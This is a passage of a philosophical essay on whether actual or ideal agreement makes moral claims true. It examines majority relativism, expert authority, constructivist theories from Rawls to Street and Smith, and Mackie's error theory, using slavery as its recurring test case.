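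If majority agreement made moral claims true, slavery would become wrong as soon as one more person changed sides and created a majority against it. An owner who beat a slave on Monday, before the change, would have done nothing wrong, but an owner who did the same on Tuesday would have. Changing the majority by force would have the same effect as changing it by persuasion. In a village of 100 people where 60 oppose slavery and 40 support it, the supporters could make slavery permissible by killing 30 of their opponents.

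A defender could require more than a bare majority. If moral truth needed 90 per cent agreement, slavery would be permissible for the first ten years and wrong for the last ten. Neither side would be right during the eighty years in between, while people were arguing about it.

Suppose a society moves over a century from universal support for a practice to universal opposition. At the end of the century, everyone calls the change progress. It was progress by their standards but a decline by their great-grandparents' standards, and the constitutive claim, that agreement makes moral claims true, supplies no third standard for comparing the two. If opinion had moved the other way, people at the end would have called that progress too, with equal justification.

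### Two replies for the reformer

Relativists can reply that a claim is true relative to a standard, and that the abolitionist need not use the majority's. "Slavery is wrong" is true relative to the abolitionist's standard in both the first year and the last. This removes the strange day in the middle of the century, because the claim's truth relative to either standard doesn't change that day. Nor do relativists have to hold that everyone ought to obey their own society. Harman complains that critics define relativism as denying all universal principles while accepting this one, and then refute it as inconsistent.

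The reply creates a problem for anyone who wants agreement to matter. If a claim can be true relative to one person's standard just as it can be relative to a million people's, the size of the agreement adds nothing. The reply also limits what the abolitionist can say about other people. Harman discusses moralities with only one member, such as that of a pacifist who thinks it would be wrong to take part in killing but won't say that it is wrong of others to do so. In Harman's view, people can make inner judgements from such a morality only about themselves. So a lone abolitionist with a wholly private standard could say "it would be wrong of me to own slaves" but could not say the same about the neighbours.

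A better reply is that the abolitionist can appeal to commitments the slaveholders already have. Harman imagines a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery, but where other parts of the basic agreement, together with the facts, imply that no one should own slaves. A myth that slaves are subhuman hides the conflict. The owners ought to free their slaves even relative to the old agreement, and a single abolitionist who sees this is right even while 99 per cent of people support slavery. When the others come to agree, they have corrected a mistake, so it makes sense to speak of progress. Some real opponents of slavery argued this way, saying that if enslaved people seemed inferior, slavery had made them so. This attacked the excuse for slavery without asking anyone to adopt a new moral principle.

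But Harman also imagines a slave society whose agreement contains nothing against slavery. Relative to that agreement, it is not true that owners ought to free their slaves. Outsiders can call the society unjust and say that slavery ought not to exist there, but they can't properly say that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves. Harman thinks such a society unlikely, because it is arbitrary to treat people differently according to whether their parents were slaves, and people feel some pressure to make their attitudes coherent. Still, inertia and the owners' desires might outweigh that pressure. Slaves can then organise and threaten to rebel, which makes it rational for the owners to accept a wider agreement.

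Harman adds that animals can't do this. Neither can infants or people with severe disabilities. If the weak get only what the strong find worth conceding, plus whatever coherence adds, then people's protection depends partly on how much trouble they can cause. That may be a fair account of how moralities arise, but it is a much less attractive account of which moral claims are true.

Internal criticism can also expose an inconsistency without showing how to resolve it. In Harman's example, once the myth about slaves collapses, the society's commitments are inconsistent. It can restore consistency by freeing the slaves or by writing an exception for them into its principle of equality. Harman says that people look for the smallest change that best satisfies their desires while making their attitudes as coherent as possible. For a rich slaveholder, that change could well be the exception. The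 abolitionist can say that the society ought to give up slavery and keep equality only if equality is the deeper commitment, and it may not be.

### Which group counts?

The worked example had one society with clear borders. Suppose instead that slaves are 40 per cent of a population and all of them oppose slavery, while 80 per cent of the free people support it. Only 48 per cent of the whole population then supports slavery. If majority agreement determines whether slavery is permissible, the answer depends on whether slaves are members of the society. The free people can't settle that by voting among themselves without already assuming that slaves aren't members.

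Kagan notes that on a relativist view the moral code may vary even between groups within one society. People often belong to several such groups. Gowans gives the example of Confucian families in the United States who think that American society should give less weight to individualism. If American norms fix the moral truth for everyone in American society, the families are mistaken simply because they are outnumbered. Wong would say that they also belong to the Confucian tradition and are correct by its norms. But Gowans finds no explanation in Wong's book of which norms apply when the two conflict. If the answer depends on each person's own mixture of memberships, moral truth comes close to varying from person to person, which Wong wants to avoid.

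A group could decide by a fair procedure, such as open discussion followed by a majority vote. Gowans grants that this gives the losers more reason to go along with the result. It doesn't give them a reason to think the result correct, because people don't usually hold their values on the grounds that a procedure produced them. The procedure also has to be fair before the vote takes place, so the vote can't create the standard of fairness.

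### Do two societies really disagree?

If each society's agreement sets the standard for its own moral claims, a slaveholder who says "slavery is permissible" and a foreign abolitionist who says "slavery is not permissible" may both be right. They would no more contradict each other than two people on the telephone who report different weather in different cities, yet the slaveholder and the abolitionist do seem to contradict each other.

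Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, distinguishes kinds of disagreement. Two people disagree in content when their beliefs cannot all be true. They can also disagree about what to do, or about how to use a word. If a slave escapes from one society to another and the owner demands the slave's return, the two societies disagree about what to do, and that conflict is real even if what each says is true. A relativist can say that they have no further disagreement.

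This is a reasonable account of a quarrel over one escaped slave. It fits less well when an abolitionist argues with a slaveholder, since the abolitionist is usually trying to persuade the slaveholder that he believes something false. Dogramaci is less sure that distant societies disagree in content at all, and doubts that intuition can tell us whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs did so about whether human sacrifice was "permissible". But Dogramaci is a realist and thinks this doesn't help relativists. If the two peoples had different concepts, each could have used its own to state truths that were not relative to anything.

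### Experts instead of societies

A defender of the consensus argument could say that moral truth is whatever moral experts, rather than societies, agree on, but then someone has to say who the experts are.

In most subjects, people can identify experts by their record. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's predictions of rain by going outside. But if the truth about a subject consists in what a group agrees on, that group has a perfect record whoever its members are. Astrologers would have one if their agreement fixed the truth about the future, and a committee of slaveholders would have one if its agreement fixed the truth about ethics. A perfect record therefore can't show which group's agreement should fix the truth. Defining experts as the people who reliably reach moral truth, and moral truth as what those people agree on, is circular and gives no way to identify either.

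In 2014 the philosopher David Enoch described a case in which someone seems to have a track record of being right about morality. Whenever a war breaks out, the narrator at first thinks it justified, while a colleague called Alon condemns it. Within weeks the narrator always comes to agree with Alon. Enoch argues that when the next war starts, the narrator should defer to Alon. That may be right, but the narrator can count Alon's successes only by comparing his opinions with something else, in this case the narrator's own later and calmer judgement. If Alon's opinion were what made the wars unjust, there would be nothing to check it against.

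We could instead pick out experts by their training or method, requiring, for example, a doctorate in moral philosophy, skill in spotting contradictions, or knowledge of the relevant facts. The definition would then no longer be circular, because none of these criteria refers to moral truth.

If this training matters because trained people are more likely to get moral questions right, then there is a truth for them to get right, and their agreement is evidence of it, as the evidential claim holds. If it matters for some other reason, a defender has to explain why philosophy graduates should determine moral truth and seminary graduates should not. Adding moral qualities such as compassion to the list only brings back Shafer-Landau's dilemma about moral requirements on judges.

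Choosing experts by their method raises a different problem, because real experts sometimes misapply their methods, for example by overlooking a contradiction. If their agreement fixes moral truth even then, it is unclear why they had to be chosen by their method. If it doesn't, moral truth depends on the result that correct use of the method would give, and the experts' actual agreement is at best a guide to that result. A defender who says this has moved from actual to ideal agreement.

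Experts can settle some matters just by agreeing. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. The astronomers had authority over a classification, and their vote changed nothing about Pluto. Moral philosophers might likewise agree on a definition of "slave", but it would not follow that they could make it permissible to own one.

### Final rulings that can be wrong

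Groups of experts issue moral rulings that other people have to follow, but this authority doesn't make the rulings correct. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difference between a final ruling and a correct one in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a game. The players first keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. No one can appeal, so in one sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scorer still has to apply the same rule and can misapply it. If the ball crosses the line and the scorer misses it, the ruling is mistaken even though it stands.

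Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is the scorer's choice. The scorer's rulings in that game can't be right or wrong, and the players' remarks about the score are just predictions of the ruling. Hart adds that an ordinary game can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough, the players are no longer playing the same game.

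Courts show the difference between a final decision and a correct one. In 1857 the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* that Black Americans could not be citizens. No higher court could overturn the ruling, but Benjamin Curtis, one of the two dissenting judges, argued that the majority had misread the Constitution. He pointed out that free Black men could vote in several states when those states ratified it. His argument would have made no sense if the law were whatever the majority of the court said.

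For expert agreement to constitute moral truth, ethics would have to be like scorer's discretion, a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is. Experts deciding whether slavery is wrong would then be making a choice rather than investigating a question, and they could not cite the suffering of slaves as evidence that one choice was correct. Moral philosophers don't argue as if they were in this position, since they give reasons for their views and criticize one another's reasons.

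Ethics committees are the closest thing ethics has to official scorers. The political scientist Keith Dowding has examined where their authority comes from, and he distinguishes content authority from governance authority. People have content authority when others should believe what they say because they know more, and governance authority when following their decisions is generally to everyone's advantage. A structural engineer, for example, has content authority about whether a bridge will hold, while someone who coordinates a group can have governance authority without being wiser than the people who follow.

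Dowding finds governance authority in three kinds of body. Public commissions advise governments, which seldom adopt all their advice and remain responsible for the law. Committees in hospitals and universities decide whether research may go ahead. Dowding compares them to building inspectors, who apply existing rules and get their power from the law and their institutions. Commercial advisers help firms meet legal requirements and public expectations. Much of what these bodies contribute is factual or legal. Under British law, the committee that advises the government on animal experiments must include doctors or vets, a lawyer and someone who has held a licence for such experiments. It need not include a philosopher, though one usually sits on it.

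Dowding's argument is mainly about whether moral experts know more than other people, and someone could reject his answer while accepting his account of committees. A hospital has good reasons to let a committee's decision stand, because patients need protection, researchers need to know what they are allowed to do, and somebody has to decide. These reasons would apply even if its members were no better than anyone else at telling right from wrong. When a committee rejects a drug trial, the researcher must not run it, but can still believe it would have been ethical and say so in an appeal.

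## Agreement under ideal conditions: constructivism

A researcher who appeals against an ethics committee's decision might argue that its members would have approved the trial if they had understood the data. Many constructivists think moral truth similarly depends on what people would agree to in better conditions, rather than on what they actually agree to. On their view, an act is wrong if people choosing in the right conditions would agree on principles that forbid it. A whole society can therefore be mistaken, because it can live by principles that nobody would choose in those conditions.

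Constructivists disagree about who does the choosing and what the right conditions are, and some of them don't rely on agreement at all.

### Rawls and Milo: choosing without knowing who you are

John Rawls brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory in lectures he published in 1980 as "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought political arguments reach a stalemate when each side claims to know the moral truth and accuses the other of being blind to it. He suggested looking instead for principles that all citizens could accept from a fair starting point, which he called the original position.

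The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the choosers as free and equal persons who jointly commit themselves to principles of justice for a democratic society. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", which means they know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own characteristics, their place in society or what they think makes a life good. They therefore can't favour people like themselves. Rawls argued that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, which rules out slavery, and would allow economic inequalities only if these were attached to positions open to all and benefited the worst off.

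*Rawls on Kantian Constructivism* (Jezzi 2016) examines what Rawls thought this choice achieves. Rawls writes that there are no moral facts "apart from the procedure of construction as a whole", so the choosers don't detect facts that already existed. This resembles the constitutive claim with ideal choosers in place of real ones, though in the same lectures Rawls prefers to call the principles "most reasonable for us" rather than true, where "us" means people who already think of themselves as free and equal members of a democratic society. Jezzi concludes that the lectures involve a view on which moral truth depends on the procedure, although Rawls sets it out without defending it as his own.

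Ronald Milo's *Contractarian Constructivism* (1995) holds that an act is wrong if and only if rational contractors, under suitable conditions, would choose a social order that prohibits it. The contractors have no beliefs about right and wrong, so they are choosing rules to live by rather than trying to work out whether lying is wrong. "Lying is wrong" is true because they would choose a rule against lying. For Milo, wrongness consists in being prohibited by such an agreement, so the duty to be honest doesn't come from an imagined promise.

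Milo's contractors know the relevant general facts and have only the desires that nearly all people share, such as the desires to avoid pain and death and to have love, respect and freedom. Milo thinks people with these desires would have reason to prohibit lying, rape, torture and slavery, whatever their society approves of.

Milo concedes in a footnote that a thick veil of ignorance removes every difference among the contractors. They then have nothing to bargain about, and one person's choice would do as well as the agreement of a million. He still speaks of agreement because it helps to express the idea that everyone can accept the rules. The same is true of Rawls's theory, where the choice of rules also depends mostly on the contractors' ignorance and little on their agreement.

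### Scanlon and Habermas: choosing as yourself

Agreement matters more when people know who they are and have different interests. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. People may object to a principle because of the burden it would place on them, but they have to compare that burden with the one the alternatives would place on somebody else.

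In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Jones can reasonably reject a principle that would let the station wait until the match ends, because his agony is much worse than any one viewer's disappointment. The viewers can't add their disappointments together, since each has to object on their own behalf.

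Jürgen Habermas, in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as participants in a free discussion. They must be able to accept the foreseeable consequences for everyone's interests of everyone following the norm, and to prefer these to those of the known alternatives. In such a discussion, anyone able to speak and argue may join in, make or question any claim, and express wishes and needs, and nobody may use force or threats to stop them. Habermas thought that people who argue seriously already take these rules for granted. For example, it would be absurd to say that we convinced ourselves a rule was fair by silencing half the people it affects.

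A philosopher can think through Rawls's choice alone. Habermas wanted people to actually hold the discussion, because nobody can be sure in advance how others will understand their own interests. Real discussions always fall short of the ideal, so their results can be wrong. In *Truth and Justification* (1999), Habermas added that a factual statement might be false even if people would accept it in ideal conditions, but that moral rightness is nothing more than such acceptance. This is the constitutive claim in its ideal form. On this view, if slaves say that they accept slavery, their acceptance does nothing to justify it unless they would also accept it in a discussion where they could safely refuse.

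### Korsgaard and Street: starting from one agent

Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street are also constructivists, but neither makes moral truth depend on what a group would agree to. Philosophers dispute what constructivist views have in common. In *Constructivism about reasons*, Southwood (2018) rejects both the usual definition, which refers to a procedure, and Street's, which refers to a standpoint. Southwood emphasises standards of correct reasoning instead.

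In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard defends what she calls procedural realism, the view that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Substantive realists, in her terms, believe that the procedures are correct because they track independent facts. Her own procedure comes from Kant and requires people to act only on principles that could be laws for everyone.

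Korsgaard argues that this requirement binds everyone who acts for reasons. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they rely on what she calls practical identities, descriptions under which they value themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Camille, an artist, French citizen and lover of Auguste, who has special obligations because of each role. A role binds her only if she endorses it on reflection. But Korsgaard thinks that our ends have value only because we, as rational beings, confer value on them. Anyone who values anything is therefore committed to valuing humanity, meaning the capacity for rational choice, in themselves and in others. A Mafioso can't justify his conduct by principles that apply to everyone, so he violates a commitment of his own, even if everyone he knows approves.

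Critics doubt that whatever a thing's value depends on must itself be valuable. If nobody were ever ill, cures would have no value, but this doesn't make illness valuable. Korsgaard replies that some principles are part of what it is to act, much as giving shelter is part of what it is to be a house. David Enoch asked in 2006 why anyone should care about being an agent in this demanding sense. A person could be content to be a "shmagent", who does things very like actions but doesn't accept Korsgaard's principles.

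Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on an agent's standpoint, but denies that every standpoint leads to morality. She calls her view Humean constructivism, after David Hume. Greif describes her example of two simple organisms, one of which values only survival and the other only its own death. Each comes across a poisonous plant. The first has a reason not to eat it, even if it doesn't know the plant is poisonous, and the second has a reason to eat it. On Street's view, neither organism is mistaken in what it values, because there is no standard outside its own values to judge them by.

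The only rules Street imposes are those a creature must follow to count as valuing anything. Suppose a man claims he must get home before midnight, knows that the last train is the only way, and sees no reason to catch it. Then he doesn't really judge that he must get home. People can still be wrong about their reasons, through ignorance or incoherence, but only by the standards of their own values.

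The objection that a society can't make slavery permissible by agreeing to it therefore doesn't apply to Korsgaard or Street. For Korsgaard, slavery would be wrong even if everyone endorsed it. For Street, neither an abolitionist's reasons nor a slaveholder's depend on majority opinion. Rawls, Milo, Scanlon and Habermas also escape the objection in its simple form, since they don't base morality on whatever agreement happens to exist. But they have to explain why an agreement that nobody has made should settle moral questions.

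### Is it the agreement or the conditions?

Russ Shafer-Landau's *Moral Realism* (2003) poses a dilemma for constructivism. If the ideal conditions include moral requirements, those requirements, rather than the agreement, would explain the result. If they don't, the choosers might agree on something abhorrent.

A small change to Rawls's original position can change what the choosers agree to. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi described a similar choice, in which each chooser has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in the society. Harsanyi argued that rational choosers would then maximise average well-being. Suppose they must choose between two societies of 100 people. In one, 90 masters have a well-being of 100 each and 10 slaves have a well-being of 10 each, so the average is 91. In the other, everyone is free and has a well-being of 80. Harsanyi's choosers would pick the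 slave society, while Rawls's choosers, who don't know the odds and want the worst position to be as good as possible, would pick the free one.

Both groups are rational and impartial, but they treat risk differently. A utilitarian can object that real slavery has surely never come close to these figures, but this reply makes the wrongness of slavery depend on them. If Rawls makes his choosers cautious to protect people whom others would be willing to sacrifice, the result comes from a moral conviction he held before the choosing began.

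Rawls could accept this. He openly built the idea of free and equal persons into the original position, and he aimed to find principles for people who share that idea. But his view can't be a complete account of what makes moral claims true, because it doesn't explain why people ought to treat one another as free and equal.

Someone might try to explain that in the same way, as the result of a further procedure. Hussain's *A Problem for Ambitious Metanormative Constructivism* raises a problem for this. Suppose "Bishop Stubbs was irrational" is true only because a certain procedure would yield it. If a claim about what the procedure would yield is itself normative, then it too is true only because a procedure would yield it, and so on without end. But we can write an equally endless series for "Bishop Stubbs was not irrational", and nothing at any stage makes one series hold rather than the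 other. Hussain adapts this argument from one Bertrand Russell used against a different theory, and thinks constructivists should worry about it but might find an answer. The argument doesn't apply to Rawls or Scanlon, who leave some of their normative terms unconstructed.

Milo accepts that no theory of this kind can be completely neutral. He sets up the conditions so that obviously wrong acts count as wrong, and he treats the wrongness of lying, rape and torture as fixing what the words "morally wrong" refer to. If the contractors turned out to permit torture for amusement, Milo would change his description of them and keep his view of torture. He denies that this is cheating, because he assumes that torture is wrong and is trying to explain what its wrongness might consist in, not to prove it.

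This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity. Chemists who wanted to know what water is also had to start with samples that everyone called water. But the answer weakens the case for agreement in particular. If we may keep adjusting the contractors until they give the verdicts we already accept, we could adjust an ideal dictator in the same way, and the match would be just as good. Milo needs a further reason to think that the contractors' agreement makes torture wrong. His reason is that morality consists of impartial limits on conduct that are acceptable to everyone, and an agreement expresses this better than a dictator's orders would.

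Milo also keeps the moral content of his conditions to a minimum, which leaves many questions open. He thinks the contractors would require people to save a life if it meant getting their clothes wet, but not if it meant risking the loss of a limb. For cases in between, there may be no truth about how much a person has to sacrifice. The contractors might leave such matters to each society's conventions, which people would settle after learning what they care about. Some moral truths would then depend on actual agreement, but only within limits the contractors had set.

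Greif raises a similar difficulty for Street, whose rules are meant to have no moral content. Joe values his long-term health and also enjoys smoking. If he starts from his health, he should give up cigarettes, but if he starts from his enjoyment of smoking, he should stop worrying about his health. Street says he should start from whichever value he holds more strongly. Greif replies that someone who starts from the weaker value may be irrational but is still valuing something, so following this rule is not part of what it is to value something. Street would then have to add a rule that isn't purely formal, or accept that there is often no answer to what people with conflicting values should do.

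Korsgaard's theory would avoid the dilemma if it worked, because she claims to derive moral requirements from the nature of action without making any moral assumptions. But the derivation depends on her argument about the value of humanity.

### Could ideal choosers be wrong?

Even if we knew what people would choose in ideal conditions, it seems sensible to ask whether their choice was right. Timmons (1996), in *Constructivism, Moral*, calls a mistake in the ideal choice itself "deep moral error". Constructivists can explain ordinary errors, such as a society's acceptance of principles that ideal choosers would reject. But if the ideal choice is what makes moral principles true, it can't be mistaken. So if the question makes sense, moral truth seems to be distinct from the ideal choice.

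Timmons suggests two replies for constructivists. The first is that ordinary moral thinking may not be precise enough to imply that deep error is possible. It is difficult to imagine discovering that a ban on torture for fun was a mistake. The second is that we have good reason to question any supposedly ideal choice, because it's hard to tell whether the conditions were ideal. The choosers would need a great deal of information, freedom from bias and the ability to give each person's interests their proper weight. When we doubt their verdict, we may really be doubting that they met these requirements.

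The second reply explains much of the doubt people have in practice, since no one has ever met an ideal chooser. It works less well when we stipulate that the conditions hold. We can be certain that Harsanyi's choosers are rational and impartial, because we imagined them that way, and it still makes sense to say that they were wrong to choose slavery. Asking whether they chose wrongly does seem pointless if the conditions include giving everyone's interests their proper weight. But "proper" is a moral word, so anyone who relies on it faces Shafer-Landau's dilemma again.

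### Is Scanlon's test redundant?

Judith Jarvis Thomson, writing in 1990 about an early version of Scanlon's theory, could not believe that torturing babies for fun is wrong because certain principles would forbid it. She thought instead that people would agree to forbid such torture because it is so obviously wrong. If the baby's agony makes it reasonable to reject a principle that allows torture, the agony seems to make the torture wrong too, and the test of reasonable rejection would then add nothing to the explanation.

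Scanlon replied that he was describing what wrongness is, not which features make particular acts wrong. The agony makes the torture wrong, but to be wrong is to be impossible to justify to others by principles they couldn't reasonably reject. In later work he allowed that being unjustifiable in this way might be only one of the properties that make acts wrong.

His defenders also point out that a reason to reject a principle doesn't by itself show that an act is wrong, because the test compares the objections of different people. An airline pilot with failing eyesight has a reason to object to a rule that would end the pilot's career. But the passengers have a much stronger objection to letting the pilot fly, so grounding the pilot isn't wrong.

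Thomson's supporters can say that the comparison of burdens then determines what is wrong, and that we needn't imagine anyone rejecting anything. Scanlon would answer that the comparison matters to us because we want to be able to justify ourselves to other people. Even if this attractive account of why people care about right and wrong is correct, agreement has a small part in it. What people could reasonably reject depends on their reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Scanlon doesn't think truths about reasons are constructed from anything.

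### The coherent Caligula

In 1999 the philosopher Allan Gibbard asked about a Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as possible and whose values are fully coherent. Street accepts that, on her view, this Caligula has most reason to torture people if he also knows all the facts.

Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, defends Street. The historical Caligula was probably neither well informed nor reflective, and may well have been wrong by his own standards. A perfectly coherent Caligula would be more like an alien than a human being, and our intuitions about such a creature may not be worth much. Human beings share an evolutionary history, many needs and a good deal of knowledge, so their standpoints overlap. For example, nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Hopster suggests that a moral judgement is more objective when it follows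 from a wider variety of standpoints, which lets Street accept a kind of objectivity without any facts independent of people's attitudes.

Hopster also cites the finding about alien species that Sousa and colleagues disputed, but no one had tested people's views of a perfectly coherent torturer. As a last resort, Hopster proposes not counting Caligula as a moral agent. This changes only what we call him. His victims would still suffer, and the rest of us could have good reasons to intervene, but we still couldn't truly say that he had any reason to stop.

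The objection also works with a more realistic case. Greif imagines Alex, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets his past. If nothing in Alex's old values counted against racism, then on Street's view he had no reason to leave the Klan, and he is wrong to think that he did. Hopster had already discussed a similar former Klansman, whom Gary Jaeger described in 2015. That man's old values may well have contained a reason to detest his racism, even if he hadn't noticed it. If they contained none, Hopster thinks it would be odd for him to criticise his former self for failing to find one. But a man who discovers that he was a racist without even a suppressed sense of decency seems to have more to regret than a man who had one.

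James Lenman, who is also a Humean, rules out torture for fun by requiring people to work out norms together as members of a lasting community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that someone like Caligula is a sign of political breakdown, not of a failure of reflection. But this requirement may not give Caligula a reason to take part if he doesn't want to live with others on terms they could accept.

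### Smith: would fully rational people converge?

Michael Smith tried to rule out a coherent Caligula. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that people have a reason to do something in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of them would want them to do it in those circumstances. To be fully rational, a person must have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and must deliberate correctly, which includes making their desires as coherent and unified as possible. Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would end up with the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, a fully rational Caligula would want not to torture anyone, provided that other fully rational agents would want him not to.

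Each of Smith's agents would reach the same desires alone, so their agreement results from their rationality and not from a bargain between them. His claim is much stronger than anything Street accepts, because she thinks that people who begin with different values may end with different ones, however well they reason.

His evidence was that moral argument often works. People once disagreed deeply about slavery, and argument helped bring most of them to the same view. People also argue about current disputes as though everyone could come to accept one answer. This gives some support to the claim that human beings in similar circumstances would converge, but much less to the claim that all possible rational agents would. If human values overlap because of a shared evolutionary history, as Hopster suggests, humans could agree completely even if reason did not require it. Opinions can also converge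 because people copy one another.

A more direct argument for convergence would show that reason requires certain desires. Milo reports that Smith argued in 1989 that someone who believes another person is in pain is rationally required to want to relieve it, just as people are required to want the means to their ends. Milo found this highly contentious. Someone like Caligula who is indifferent to others' pain, or enjoys it, doesn't obviously contradict himself, whereas something is plainly wrong with a person who wants to get home but doesn't care at all about catching the only train there.

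Smith thought that when we call something a reason, we mean that it would be a reason for anyone in those circumstances. He concluded that if fully rational agents would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind that moral claims presuppose, and the error theorists are right. Street would say that each agent still has reasons, which differ from those of other agents, so on her account the same discovery would support a form of relativism. Convergence could also be partial. If rational agents would all oppose torture for fun but would differ about eating meat, Smith's account could allow moral truths about torture but none about meat.

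### Does ideal agreement help the consensus argument?

The consensus argument begins with agreement that already exists. Its defenders could appeal to ideal agreement instead to condemn a slave society, but they would then have to show what people would agree on in ideal conditions, and no survey can do that. Even if 95 per cent of philosophers accept a principle today, they would have to be enough like fully informed and impartial people for this to show what such people would accept. On this view, existing agreement would be evidence of moral truth rather than what makes moral claims true.

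David Copp ties moral truth more closely to real societies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the true moral standards for a society are those it would be rational for the society to choose, given its needs, values and circumstances. What a society needs is partly a matter of fact, and its members can all agree about it and still be wrong, so this theory doesn't support the consensus argument either.

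Rawls comes nearest to combining the two kinds of agreement. The original position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is a way of working out what follows from values that citizens of a liberal democracy already accept, such as freedom and equality. Those values resemble agreed axioms, and the original position resembles an agreed method of reasoning from them, so it is a very good model for the consensus argument. But the resulting principles are reasonable "for us", and Rawls hesitated to call them true. Aristotle's fellow citizens could have built a similar procedure on their shared belief in natural hierarchy. If they had represented the choosers as naturally unequal, they could have reached principles that were reasonable for them and that might well have allowed slavery.

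## Error theory and agreed standards

Rawls's citizens and Aristotle's could each have reached principles that were reasonable for them. An error theorist would say that neither set of principles is true, and that a fairer procedure or wider agreement would not make either set true. The classic case for this view is in the first chapter of J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977).

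Mackie begins with what people mean when they make moral claims. He imagines a scientist who wonders whether it would be wrong to do research connected with bacteriological warfare. The scientist wants to know whether the work would be wrong in itself, not whether he wants the job or could happily recommend it to anyone in his position. A poll of his colleagues wouldn't tell him whether it was wrong in that sense. *Not Just Errors* (Moberger 2017) quotes Mackie as saying that such a person supposes that some requirements are simply there, without being the requirements of any person or group, or even of God.

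Mackie then argues that the world contains no such requirements. Most requirements have an obvious source, such as a law, an employer's orders or a person's own goals, and a person who lacks the goal or leaves the job can ignore them. A moral requirement would have to give people reasons to act regardless of what they wanted or had agreed to. Mackie thinks that anything with this power would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe". Realists reply that numbers and logical truths are strange too, so strangeness alone is a poor reason to deny that something exists. Mackie also cites the extent of moral disagreement as evidence for his view.

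There are two ways to understand the power Mackie had in mind. On the stronger reading, anyone who truly knows the good is moved to pursue it, as Plato thought. On the weaker reading, the wrongness of an act gives everyone a reason not to do it, but people can ignore that reason. Berker (2019), in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, notes that some interpreters, including Richard Joyce, find only the weaker idea in Mackie's argument. The weaker reading makes the argument better, because people often seem to do things they know are wrong.

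### Why shared values are not objective values

The philosopher R. M. Hare doubted that there was a real dispute about whether values are objective. He asked readers to imagine one world with values built into its fabric and another in which those values have been annihilated, but where people go on caring about the same things. Hare thought there was no difference between the two worlds.

Mackie replied that something backs up people's concerns in the first world but not in the second. In the first world, people could also come to care about something just by finding out that it was valuable. In the second, they would have to develop a new feeling, and no fact about value would make that feeling correct.

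Suppose that everyone in the second world comes to hate cruelty. Their agreement could be complete and last forever, but it would still only be many people having the same attitude. Mackie calls such shared values intersubjective and adds that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". Objective values would not have to be shared either, since everyone might fail to notice them. Mackie also argues that consistency does not make values objective. A person can condemn cruelty in everyone, including themselves, and still recognise that the condemning is only something they do.

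A defender of the consensus argument may say that this requirement is too strict, because claims about prices are true even though prices depend on people. Mackie could accept this about prices, since nobody who names a price thinks it is independent of what people would pay. The disagreement is about whether moral claims are similar. Mackie's scientist seems to want to know something he couldn't learn from any fact about other people's attitudes.

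### Apples and sheepdogs

Mackie thinks some evaluations can be true. According to Berker, he accepts that people can evaluate things objectively in relation to agreed or assumed standards, as when they grade apples or award prizes at sheepdog trials. If graders have agreed that a top-grade apple must be a certain size and free of blemishes, then whether a particular apple is top grade is a question of fact, which a grader can get wrong or, if bribed, lie about.

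Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, points out that Mackie extends this to justice. If a court convicts someone it knows to be innocent, the verdict is unjust in the sense that it conflicts with what the law and the facts together require, and this can be true without anything strange existing.

Mackie denies that the standards themselves have any authority over people who don't share the purposes behind them. Standards for grading apples aren't arbitrary, because they reflect what people want apples for. But a cider maker who wants small, bitter apples makes no mistake by ignoring the grades.

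Mackie used the same distinction to answer an argument by John Searle, who tried in 1964 to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Jones says "I promise to pay you five dollars", so Jones has made a promise, so Jones ought to pay. According to Ridge, Mackie thought that Searle had confused two ways of speaking about promising. Someone who describes the practice from outside, as a sociologist might, can conclude only that its rules require Jones to pay. Someone who speaks from within the practice can say that Jones ought to pay, but is then also endorsing the rules, and that endorsement doesn't follow from the facts about the practice.

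### If "wrong" means "forbidden by our standards"

A defender of the consensus argument can build on what Mackie grants. If "wrong" means "forbidden by the standards we share", then "slavery is wrong" is true among us in the same way as "this apple is top grade". It isn't a matter of opinion, since a person can misread the standards or get the facts wrong. Moral argument makes sense as an attempt to work out what the standards imply, and none of this requires mysterious entities. If this is what moral claims mean, many of them are true and error theory is false.

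Several scholars think that Mackie would have accepted much of this. Berker counts 46 places where Mackie states his thesis as a denial of objective values, and none where he says that there are no moral values. Later chapters of Mackie's book defend particular moral views, which would be odd if he thought them all untrue. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then asking whether God is wise and loving. Moberger adds that Mackie usually attributes the mistake to "most people" or to "many" moral judgements, which allows that some moral judgements are free of it.

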